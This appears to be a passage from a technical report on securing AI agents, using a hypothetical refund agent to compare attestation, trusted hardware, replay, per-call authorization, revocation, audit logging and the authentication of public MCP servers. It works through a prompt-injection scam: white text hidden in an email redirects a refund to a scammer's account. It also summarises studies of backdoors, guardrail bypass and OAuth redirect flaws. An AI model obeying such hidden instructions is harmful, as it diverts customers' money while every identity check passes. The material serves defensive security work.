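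In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested the procedure with a software imitation of a security chip. Each signed report contained a digest representing the model, a nonce and a hash of the agent's recorded action. A simple verifier accepted the correct report, marked a report with a different model digest as "Contested" and a reused report as "Expired", and rejected a forged action attached to a genuine report. The messages therefore work as intended, but the experiment gives no evidence about real hardware, and the digest didn't come from an actual model file.

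### Attestation in a credential

In AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues let a credential contain attestation evidence but don't require a particular evidence format or type of verifier. Two companies could therefore both follow AIMS and be unable to interpret each other's attestations. An individual IETF draft from February 2026 is more specific. A proxy collects evidence from the operating system and hardware, and a RATS verifier then helps decide whether to issue or renew the agent's credential.

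Acme could require a good result before issuing an SVID. The payments service would then receive an ordinary SVID and have to trust Acme's checks. If the payments company wanted to apply its own rules, Acme could include the result in the credential. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because the agent carries a result that somebody else has checked.

In the background-check model, the agent sends its evidence to the payments service, which forwards it to a verifier that the payments company trusts. The payments company doesn't have to rely on Acme's verifier, but the evidence may reveal details of Acme's systems.

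An attestation result also goes out of date. With SPIRE's default settings, someone who changed the prompt just after a renewal would have about half an hour until the next check. Even if that check failed, the existing certificate would work for another half hour. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes repeating attestation every 60 seconds in a healthcare system and estimates that each round trip takes at least 200 milliseconds. A refund could tolerate that delay, so Acme could require a new attestation for each payment.

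The fields for describing a model are not settled. In 2025 the IETF published the Entity Attestation Token, a general format for attestation claims. IETF's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, an individual draft, would add claims about the integrity of the model's parameters, the origin of its training data and limits on the data it may use. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an earlier draft with a field for a model's fingerprint, has expired. For now, Acme and the payments company would have to agree on their own fields.

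### Measuring the refund agent

A small change to the configuration produces a completely different hash. Suppose one settings file contains only the number of refunds that the agent may propose for each ticket, and a developer changes it from 1 to 2. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the two versions give:

```
1   6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
2   d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
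```

An extra space would also change the hash, so Acme must always write out the configuration in the same format, with the tools in the same order, or it will get false alarms.

| Part | What Acme would hash | Why it matters | Can Acme measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Container image | It contains the loop and any fixed limits | Yes |
| System prompt | Exact text | It contains Acme's instructions to the model | Yes |
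| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and parameters | The model uses them to choose tools | Yes, as the agent receives them |
| Tool code | Source code or image | New code can do something else under the same name | Only for tools that Acme runs |
| Model | Weights, and any adapter (a small file of extra weights) | It determines which tools the agent calls | Only if Acme hosts the model |
| Generation settings | Values such as the amount of randomness | They affect the model's answers | Yes, for the settings Acme sends |

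Companies already use tools that record where their software came from. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that these tools don't yet cover models, prompt templates or tool descriptions, so Acme would have to add measurements of them itself.

### Signed configuration records

The easiest method is to sign a description of the approved agent. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) puts the model's name and a hash of the agent's tool list in the agent's X.509 certificate. The list contains each tool's name, version and permissions, and a hash of its source code if available. Before the agent can use a protected credential, software hashes the current tool list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If someone added a web browser to the refund agent, the agent would lose access until Acme approved a new certificate.

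The checks are fast. In Zhou's tests, verifying a chain of certificates took about 0.1 milliseconds, and hashing 100 tools took half that. In a system of five agents that made real calls to Claude, all the checks and record-keeping took 10 milliseconds out of about a minute. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. Ordinary OAuth detected none of the attacks, but Zhou chose attacks that break the rules the new system enforces, so this comparison is weak evidence that the new system is better.

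The method assumes that the software doing the comparison receives the agent's real configuration. In one attack, the certificate specified Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system detected the different name. A compromised agent could report the approved name while using another model. Sokolov raises the same objection to signed records in general, because a signature shows which key signed a record, but the software holding that key may itself be under suspicion. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also has this weakness, since it compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved values in the same process as the agent.

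Acme can't inspect the code of a tool that another company runs, but it can check the tool's description. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes ETDI, a scheme that authenticates versioned definitions of MCP tools. This would help Acme detect a rewritten description, though the tool's owner could still change the code behind it.

Despite these limits, signed records are worth having. Checking them takes almost no effort and would reveal that a developer had accidentally deleted the refund limit from the prompt.

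### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from other software, including the main operating system. The hardware or the cloud platform measures the program as it loads and signs a report with a key that the program can't change, so a compromised agent can't simply write its own report.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues built Omega, a system for running agents this way (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). Its central component, the Trusted Agent Platform, puts many agents in one protected virtual machine and connects them to a similarly protected graphics processor. Sharing the machine avoids having to start a new one for each agent, which took about 18 seconds per machine.

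Omega saves more time by not repeating measurements of parts that rarely change:

| Part | Time to attest | When Omega does it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and platform software | 8.3 seconds | When a user first connects |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | When the application first runs |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | When the application first runs |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | For each request |

Using Omega could delay Acme's first refund by about 25 seconds and later ones by about 0.2 seconds. The final report covers the model, any adapter, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the result. Acme could use this report to show that a proposed refund came from a particular model and program.

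Each step of an agent's task took on average 36% longer in the Omega prototype than in ordinary containers and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines, excluding attestation. The prototype ran without the hardware privilege levels that are meant to separate the agents, and without the measured startup that Omega's design requires. The experiments therefore give a reasonable idea of speed but don't test the full protection.

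Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to check the attestation protocol. Their proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. They exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, and they don't try to protect a component that an attacker compromises after it passes its check. They list model attestation as a defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Attestation would detect someone replacing the approved model with a backdoored one, but it would not detect a backdoor already in the approved model, because the hash would match.

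*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves only that a response passed through a specific public guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The developer can keep the rest of the agent secret. The hardware measures the guardrail and the program around it before the private agent loads. Each attestation report also contains a hash of the response, so the developer can't attach the report to a different response.

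The researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, and the report and the response 100 times each, and verification detected every change. Running the guardrail and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than outside the TEE, and each report added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. That is affordable for one agent that handles payments, but expensive for a company with thousands of agents.

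Jin and colleagues warn developers not to present this as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and the content-safety guardrail in their tests caught only 54% of unsafe messages. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find inputs that get past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other material that the computer doesn't execute.

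Their experiment also shows that a TEE can prove little about a model that runs elsewhere. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and even the content-safety guardrail used a model hosted by another company. The report covered the code that called these services but not the weights that produced the answers. Jin and colleagues leave each verifier to decide whether to trust the services.

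For a refund agent on Acme's own servers, a TEE mainly protects against attackers who have already taken over the machine. A TEE would be more useful if a vendor hosted the agent, because Acme can't inspect the vendor's servers. Acme would still need to know what the measured program does. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, stresses that evidence is useful only if the recipient can interpret it. The vendor would have to show Acme the source code or have an auditor approve the build.

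### Replaying recorded inputs

An auditor can also run the declared model again on a recorded input and compare the new answer with the original. This needs no special hardware, but the model has to give similar answers each time.

Models normally choose words partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes answers more consistent, but small differences in how processors round numbers can still change a word. The rest of the answer may then change too.

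Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at temperature zero. Answers from the same model matched in 54% of character positions on average, compared with 11% for answers from different models. Consistency ranged from 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17% for Kimi K2.5. Even with the best cut-off, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions added up to 43%, so a single replay is weak evidence of which model is running. These models are no longer the latest, so Acme would need to test whichever model it uses.

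More replays give better evidence. If a substitute model gives detectably different answers to a share *p* of tickets, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes all of them, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that:

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

With 200 checks, the limit is about 2.3%, so around 45 of the 2,000 tickets Acme handles each day could still get a different answer. The calculation also assumes that the test tickets resemble the real ones. A model with a backdoor might behave normally until a ticket contains a secret phrase that the auditor is unlikely to include by chance.

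Zhou tested backdoors by retraining three open models. Replay detected at least 90% of the backdoors in every setup, because the retraining had also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts. Zhou acknowledges that a more careful attacker might avoid changing those answers.

Replay has practical drawbacks too. The auditor needs access to the same model version and the recorded tickets, which contain customers' details. The check usually happens after the refund, and it can't show that the input was correct. If nobody can verify the order-lookup agent's answer, replaying the refund agent's model shows only that the model handled a possibly false answer in the expected way.

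### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A model's host can instead produce a mathematical proof that it ran particular weights on a particular input. The host first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it computes a proof that the customer checks against the commitment. The customer doesn't need to rerun the model or trust a hardware manufacturer.

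Generating the proofs is too slow for most agents. Zhou puts the time at about 120 seconds per proof for a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds. If each of Acme's 2,000 daily tickets needed three calls to such a model, generating the proofs would take 200 hours of computing a day, so Acme would need at least nine machines running continuously.

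Zhou also built a much faster proof, which takes 0.17 seconds for an answer of about 1,000 characters. It shows that the original answer and a replayed answer are similar, without revealing either one. But it doesn't prove that the declared model produced the replayed answer, so the auditor has to trust whoever ran the replay.

| Method | What the recipient has to trust | Measured cost | Use with a rented model |
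|---|---|---|---|
| Signed configuration record | The software that reports the configuration | About 0.1 milliseconds per certificate check | Covers only the public description |
| TEE | The hardware, the platform and the measured program | 7% to 38% slower, plus 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per report | Covers the weights only if the provider attests them |
| Replay | The recorded input and the second run | Another run of the model for each check | Gives statistical evidence while the version is available |
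| Proof of inference | The commitment and the proof system | About 120 seconds per proof for a small model | Needs the provider to produce the proofs |

### Hosted and rented models

If Acme hosts the model itself, it can hash the weights file. If it rents a model through an API, it only exchanges text with the provider. TLS confirms that the answer came from the provider's server, but Acme usually has to trust the provider about which model produced it. Zhou's certificates have the same limit with closed models. They contain a hash of the model's public description, so the provider could switch to a different model under the same name without affecting the certificate.

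There is little sign that customers can routinely get better evidence. In March 2026 Zhou described TEEs as unavailable in most services that offer language models through an interface. According to an individual IETF draft on model attestation, no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. Both works propose solutions and may therefore emphasise the problem, and providers may have added features since.

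Providers have worked on protected hardware. Jin and colleagues cite a June 2025 Anthropic report on running models in trusted virtual machines as an example of keeping data and weights secret. But a provider can protect its weights from thieves without proving to customers which weights it used. Acme should ask whether it can get signed reports, what they measure and where the provider publishes the reference values.

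Without such reports, Acme can still reduce the uncertainty. It can request a specific model version where the provider offers one and record the version with each refund. It can also run the same test tickets every day and investigate if the answers start to differ. The tests could reveal a change, but not whether the provider had replaced the weights or only adjusted the settings.

Acme could also run an open-weight model in a TEE on rented servers, as Bodea and colleagues did with a version of Llama 3.1. It could then measure the weights without relying on the cloud company's claims. But it would have to operate the model itself and could not use models available only through a provider.

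### Changes that Acme wants

Any edit changes a hash, whether it is harmless or malicious. Suppose a parcel-tracking company corrects a spelling mistake in its tool's description. The hash of the refund agent's tool list would change, and a strict check would stop refunds until somebody at Acme approved the correction.

Zhou leaves the agent's memory out of the hash, reasoning that tools determine which actions are possible, while memory and instructions affect which ones the agent chooses. This is practical, but memory is the part that a malicious ticket can change most easily. Omega protects memory while still allowing it to change. It encrypts and numbers each saved entry, so the cloud operator can't alter an entry or restore an older version undetected. This wouldn't help if the agent itself had saved a malicious instruction from a ticket.

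Tool updates are easier to handle, but somebody has to review them. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 0.1 milliseconds. This excludes review time. If each review took 15 minutes, Acme would spend 130 hours a year reviewing updates for one agent.

Zhou suggests approving a range of versions in advance, such as every 2.x release of a search tool. That saves work, but new code can then reach the agent without review. Acme should limit advance approval to tools that can't move money or read customers' data.

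Acme can accept both hashes while it changes over to an updated model, as it does for container images. Birkholz and colleagues also allow comparisons other than an exact match, so a verifier could accept any model above a minimum version. For prompts, Acme's release system could sign each approved text, and the verifier could check the signature. The verifier would then not need an update each time a prompt is edited, but anyone who stole the signing key could approve their own prompt.

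### Behaviour on new input

Even with perfect attestation, the approved model could follow the instruction hidden in the ticket, and every hash would still match. Sharma acknowledges the same limit in a design that checks the form of each action, because a harmful action in a permitted form still goes ahead and gets a clean audit record.

A hash identifies the model's weights, but nobody can use it to predict how the model will respond to a new ticket. Its behavior is even harder to predict if the agent can run code. As Zhou notes, a certificate can record that the agent has a code-running tool, but not which programs the model will write.

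Attestation makes tests more useful. If Acme tests a configuration on 500 malicious tickets and then approves it, a matching attestation report shows that the same configuration is handling real tickets. An attacker can write a ticket unlike any of the 500, so the payment program still needs its own checks.

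## Controlling an agent after it has authenticated

Suppose the customer behind Alice's ticket has forwarded a delivery email to show that a parcel never arrived. The email came from a scammer and contains white text on a white background. This text instructs any AI system handling the refund to pay it into a certain bank account because the customer's card has been closed. The payments service allows refunds to bank accounts, since cards sometimes expire. The refund agent's model follows the instruction, and the agent requests a refund of the right amount for the right order, but to the scammer's account.

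All the earlier checks pass:

| Check | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| SPIRE's inspection of the process | The registered image is running under the right service account |
| Mutual TLS or a signed request | The refund agent sent the request, and nobody altered it |
| Alice's delegation | She asked the agent to settle this ticket |
| Refund limits | 40 euros is below both her limit and the agent's |
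| Structured permission | It specifies order 58213 and 40 euros, but not who receives the money |
| Attestation | The approved model, prompt and tools are in use |

The identity checks still make the theft harder. The scammer couldn't call the payments service directly or through the newsletter program, or reuse a stolen token without its key. The scammer had to use a program that is allowed to pay refunds, and Acme can identify that program afterwards.

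### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a computer company lost its billing records. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

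A confused deputy is a program that someone uses to do what they have no authority to do themselves. Hardy traced the problem in his example to a compiler that had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and couldn't specify which one it was using for each file. He proposed that the user give the compiler a permission for one specific file, which the compiler would use to write the debugging output. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the version that affects AI agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

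OAuth delegation already keeps Alice's authority separate from the refund agent's own. This doesn't stop the scam, because Alice's instruction and the scammer's are in the same context and the agent uses her token for any request the model generates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker's request arrives as content in a document, email or tool result, whereas in an operating system it would be an explicit call. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate the caller but can't detect that an email prompted the request.

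David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, and they can make a database treat a customer's text strictly as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received. He therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, instead of relying on keeping malicious text away from the model.

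He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Taken literally, this would stop the refund agent from paying anyone, because the forwarded email came from a stranger. Acme could make the rule workable by limiting the agent to what the customer could request without further checks, such as a refund to the card that paid for the order. That would stop the scam even if nobody noticed the white text.

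### Fourteen attacks on simulated universities

Nguyen and Husain measured how much different checks help. For *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, published in November 2026, they simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They ran 14 attacks, using two of the organisations, and added four layers of defence one at a time:

- **Identity:** the caller must sign its request.
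- **Trust:** the caller needs a current certificate from an organisation that the receiver accepts.
- **Attestation:** the agent's model, tools and system prompt must match the approved versions.
- **Policy:** software outside the model checks every database read and write.

The researchers worded each attack five ways and tried each wording three times on each of five models, for 75 trials per attack. Five judge models then voted on whether the attack had failed. With no layers, 43% of attacks failed, usually because the model refused. That share rose to 49% with identity, 61% with trust, 76% with attestation and 84% with policy.

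| Layer aimed at the attack | Attack | Stopped with no layers | Stopped with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Trust | Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% |
| Trust | Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% |
| Trust | Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Trust | Certificate from another organisation's authority | 75% | 100% |
| Attestation | Replaced model | 0% | 100% |
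| Attestation | Tampered tool | 79% | 100% |
| Attestation | Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Policy | Repeat of a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Policy | Unauthorised change to another organisation's records | 15% | 71% |
| Policy | Bulk export by an insider | 96% | 81% |
| None | Prompt injection through data | 51% | 52% |
| None | Compromised agent | 44% | 67% |
| None | Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

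The replacement model did the office's work normally, so only attestation could detect the change. In the injection attack, an instruction hidden in a student's advising notes told the agent to output specific text. The defence succeeded between 51% and 53% of the time throughout, but results varied widely between models. Two never resisted the injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. Any protection therefore came from the model, and the four layers added essentially none.

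The policy layer missed some attacks because its rules depended on what the model wrote. For example, the rule against repeated transactions looked for a transaction number, which some models left out. A payment program should therefore refuse a request with a missing field.

The 84% figure depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Eight of the 14 targeted the identity, trust or attestation checks, and those checks stopped all eight. If more of the attacks had used prompt injection, the figure would have been lower. For three attacks, the researchers tested only the baseline and the layer designed to stop the attack, then filled in the other values. For the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the figure rose from 40% to 80%. Results moved by 10 to 25 points even for attacks that no layer targeted, so the apparent improvement for compromised agents is probably noise.

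The experiment also ran in a single process, with small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Four of the five judges were among the models under test, so a model could judge its own behaviour. The system checked the configuration only when a request first entered, and didn't check agents that the request reached later. The experiment is good evidence that identity checks and prompt injection are separate problems, but a poor basis for predicting how many attacks a real company would stop.

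The layers interfered little with ordinary work. Agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without them and 92% with them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

### Authorization at each tool call

In per-call authorization, ordinary software outside the model examines each tool call and its arguments before allowing it. At Acme, the separate payment program can do this. It could apply these rules to a refund:

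| Argument | Rule | Source of the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Must match the order Alice selected | Her access token |
| Amount | Must not exceed the amount in her permission or the unrefunded part of the price | Her access token and the order database |
| Payee | Must be the original card, unless the customer has separately confirmed another account | The original payment record |
| Number of refunds | Must stay within a limit for the ticket and for the day | The payment program's own count |

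The payee rule stops the scam because the payment program gets the correct payee from the original payment, not from the agent.

*aiAuthZ* describes a more general gateway that Kodathala built. The gateway runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change its rules. Each user's message carries a code computed with that user's secret key. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway finds the latest verified message and checks the sender's role, the tool's arguments and how often the agent has called the tool. By default, it refuses calls to any tool that the rules don't mention.

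Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks based on real agent incidents, running each attack five times. Among the models that completed the test, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool, but this was guaranteed because the test gave the attacker a role that couldn't use the dangerous tools. Each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The refund scam is harder to stop because the agent acts on the hidden text with Alice's own authority. Kodathala acknowledges that verifying the user doesn't help here, and that only rules on the arguments and frequency of tool calls can limit the damage.

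A second test is closer to Acme's problem. It used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and a rule that allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and password changes. However, neither of the two models completed an attack even without the gateway. The rule also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. Acme's version should interfere less with ordinary tasks because most refunds go back to the original card.

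In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) has the agent's own framework pause before each tool call and ask a policy service for a decision. Uchibeke tested this in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under permissive rules and in none of 879 under strict rules, although some of those 879 attempts did persuade the model. The median decision took 53 milliseconds.

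The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't override the rules. But Uchibeke describes the strict setting as having no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the contest doesn't show that the rules can separate good payments from bad ones. Contestants also chose which setting to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that runs the system. The paper's sample refund policy checks the amount, currency and reason code but not the payee, so it would allow the scammer's 40-euro refund if the agent gave an accepted reason.

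The location of the check also matters. Uchibeke's design relies on the agent's framework to always request a decision. A separate gateway removes that reliance only if the agent has no other way to act. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway. This is another reason for the payments service to accept refund requests only from Acme's payment program.

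### Harmful actions that the rules permit

Nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Podala Narasimha accepts "harmful but policy-compliant actions" as a remaining risk, because a policy can block known bad arguments but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. Suppose a customer falsely claims in a ticket that a parcel never arrived, and the model treats the claim as true. The order, amount and card are all correct, so the payment program pays the refund.

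Several permitted calls can also add up to a harmful result. A thief might request many small refunds, each below the limit. Uchibeke's first version checks each call separately and would miss this, although a draft of the next version keeps running totals. Totals help when the harm is a sum of money, but they are less useful for the attack in Nguyen and Husain's experiment that combined private records from two offices, because legitimate work can look exactly the same. Their system allows the combination and marks it for review.

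The objection is weaker when the rules list what an agent may do rather than what it may not. Acme can describe an acceptable refund quite precisely and send any other request to Alice. For open-ended assistants, rules can limit the damage but leave a larger risk. David C advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Revocation and short lifetimes

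When Acme discovers the scam, it may want to stop the refund agent while it investigates. But the agent's current access token may work until it expires, so the number of calls still possible is the agent's calling rate multiplied by the token's remaining lifetime. At two calls a second, a new token allows:

| Token lifetime | Calls before it expires | Cost if every call pays 40 euros |
|---|---|---|
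| 5 minutes | 2 × 300 = 600 | €24,000 |
| 1 hour | 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 | €288,000 |
| 24 hours | 2 × 86,400 = 172,800 | €6,912,000 |

These are upper limits, and the payment program can reduce them. Acme handles 2,000 tickets a day, or about one every 43 seconds, so it doesn't need two refunds a second. With a limit of ten refunds a minute, a five-minute token would allow only 50.

The number of calls also depends on how long Acme takes to notice the problem. If Acme takes half an hour and the agent received a new token just before then, the agent could make 4,200 calls in total with five-minute tokens or 10,800 with one-hour tokens. Shorter lifetimes reduce the calls made after Acme notices, but not the 3,600 made before.

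Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, but expiry ends access only if somebody also stops the renewals. SPIRE would keep renewing the refund agent's SVID because the process still matches its registration entry. If Acme only deleted the entry, a newly issued SVID could work for another hour, and the agent could use it just before it expired to get one more five-minute access token, for a total of up to 65 minutes of access, or 7,800 calls. Acme should therefore first disable the agent at the authorization server, which would reduce the maximum to five minutes.

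The payment program can stop refunds even sooner by refusing all requests from `refund-agent`. Podala Narasimha recommends a rehearsed "kill switch" that revokes the agent's identity, ends its gateway sessions, isolates it from the network and shuts down its running copies. If every action has to pass through the gateway, revoking the agent's access stops it from acting even if a copy keeps running, but none of these measures recovers money already paid out.

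### Shared security signals

If the agent can also call other companies directly, blocking it at Acme's payment program won't stop those calls. Those companies need to be warned that something has changed, and the OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to warn them. Kasselman and colleagues suggest using it with a companion standard, either the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile or Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination.

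Suppose the payments company subscribes to Acme's signals:

1. Acme disables the refund agent and sends a signal that identifies it and reports the change.
2. The payments company matches the agent to its open sessions and stored tokens.
3. It ends the sessions and discards the tokens, or reduces the agent's permissions if the signal reports only a higher risk.
4. It refuses further calls until the agent gets authorization that reflects the new situation.

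Signals can also report a suspended user, a revoked session or a suspected replay of a token. If Acme suspended Alice's account, the payments company could stop refunds under her name while still accepting the agent's work for her colleagues. The payments company can also send signals to Acme, since it might be the first to notice that several refunds are going to the same bank account.

Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to act without undue delay and to stop using cached decisions that are no longer valid. But they don't set a time limit, and subscribing is optional. Acme should therefore require signals and a maximum response time in its contract with the payments company. It should also keep tokens short-lived in case a signal arrives late or not at all.

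Token introspection is more immediate because the service checks with the authorization server that a token is still active before accepting a call. At two calls a second, this adds 7,200 requests an hour, and refunds stop if the authorization server is unavailable. These drawbacks are acceptable for actions that move money. For order lookups, expiry and signals are probably enough.

All these methods depend on somebody detecting the problem. Nobody can send a signal about the scam until Acme, the payments company or the customer notices the wrong payee. Refused calls can give an earlier warning. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so Acme should investigate if the refund agent suddenly starts requesting unfamiliar payees, even if the payment program refuses every request.

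### Records that explain the payment

To find out why 40 euros went to a stranger, Acme has to join records from several systems. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for audit logs, but that minimum covers only part of the explanation:

| Question | Record | Who has it | Required by the AIMS minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent made the request? | `refund-agent`'s SPIFFE ID | Payment program | Yes |
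| For whom? | Alice | Payment program | Yes |
| What did it request, and what was the decision? | Service, action and approval | Payment program | Yes |
| When, and for which task? | Time and a shared transaction number | Every system | Yes |
| What was known about the agent's condition? | Any security check or risk level that affected the decision | Payment program or authorization server | Yes |
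| Did anyone later restrict its access? | Revocation and its cause | Authorization server | Yes |
| Which values did it send? | Order, amount and payee | Payment program | Not explicitly |
| What had the model read? | Ticket, forwarded email and tool results | Refund agent | No |
| What did the model return? | Text that selected the payment | Refund agent | No |
| Where did the money go? | Payment confirmation | Payments company | No |

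With only the required fields, an investigator would see an authorised agent making an approved refund for Alice. They would need the email in the model's input to recognise the attack. David C suggests that companies consider logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Acme would then store customers' messages in another place, so it should restrict access to these logs and delete the messages when it no longer needs them.

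The shared transaction number should begin with the ticket and go with every request, including the one to the payments company. If each system creates its own number, investigators will have to match records by time and amount, which is unreliable when many refunds are for 40 euros.

Kasselman and colleagues also require logs that reveal tampering. Nguyen and Husain do this by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one and signing the result. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Their system doesn't detect when someone removes the newest entries, because the remaining hashes still match. Acme can solve this by regularly sending the latest hash to a separate system that the log's administrators can't change.

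Nguyen and Husain record only a hash of each tool's arguments, which protects private data but makes investigation harder. Acme could use the hash to confirm a suspected payee, but it couldn't read the payee from the log. Kodathala's gateway instead encrypts the full contents and can erase them later while keeping the hashes, so the record of each decision can still be checked.

If the payments company disputes what Acme requested, it may not accept Acme's own log as evidence. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record that ties the authorization decision to the exact request that the agent's system sent. The record could show that someone changed the payee after approval. In the refund scam, the record would match the request, so Acme would still need the ticket and the forwarded email to explain why the agent chose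 that account.

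## What current deployments do and how to check one

Acme's refund agent has so far followed the standards closely, but many real deployments don't. The most detailed evidence comes from MCP servers, because researchers can find them on the public internet and test how they respond to an unknown client.

### Authentication on public MCP servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines on the internet, for text typical of MCP, such as `tools/list`, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A script then sent each address the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

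| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A server in the first row runs its tools for anyone who connects. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of these servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. The company had forgotten to add authentication, so anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

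The 40.55% is therefore not the share of companies that expose private data. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, where a company like Acme would keep its order lookups.

The table also doesn't show how many servers can identify the agent that is calling. A static key identifies at most the customer who received it. OAuth can identify the agent, but on a server with open registration, the program supplies its own name.

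### Flaws in the OAuth servers

The researchers then tested some of the OAuth servers in more detail. Registering by hand with each one would have taken too long, so they considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, and seven that completed the login without any user. They could not test another 573, including 316 with strict enterprise access controls. That left 119, or about 5% of the OAuth servers.

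All 119 had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335.

| Flaw | Servers | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any redirect address | 114 (95.8%) | An attacker's program can register and receive users' login codes |
| PKCE is optional or weakened | 81 (68.1%) | A thief can redeem a stolen login code |
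| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 (60.5%) | Users can't see where their login code will go |
| The login request can contain an unregistered redirect address | 28 (23.5%) | An attacker can divert a genuine program's login code |
| The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) | An attacker can use a familiar program's name |
| PKCE protects the login to the MCP server but not its onward login to another service | 12 (10.1%) | A thief can redeem a code from the second login |
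| The onward login contains an unprotected redirect address | 7 (5.9%) | An attacker can change where the code goes |
| A login code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) | A thief can reuse it |
| The value that links a login to its reply is missing or predictable | 3 (2.5%) | An attacker can connect a user's session to the wrong login |

Suppose the payments company's MCP server has the first flaw. An attacker registers a program called "Acme refund agent" with a redirect address on the attacker's website, then sends Alice a login link. The link opens the payments company's real login page. If she approves, the server sends the login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token and can then use Alice's account. The real refund agent's SVID does not protect Alice because the attacker registered a separate client.

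PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) stops someone who intercepts a login code from redeeming it. The program generates a random secret, sends a hash of it with the login request, and sends the secret itself when it redeems the code. A malicious program on Alice's laptop might intercept the code but wouldn't know the secret. PKCE doesn't prevent the registration attack, because the attacker starts that login and chooses the secret. To prevent it, the server has to restrict redirect addresses or, as Zhou and colleagues also suggest, replace open registration with metadata documents.

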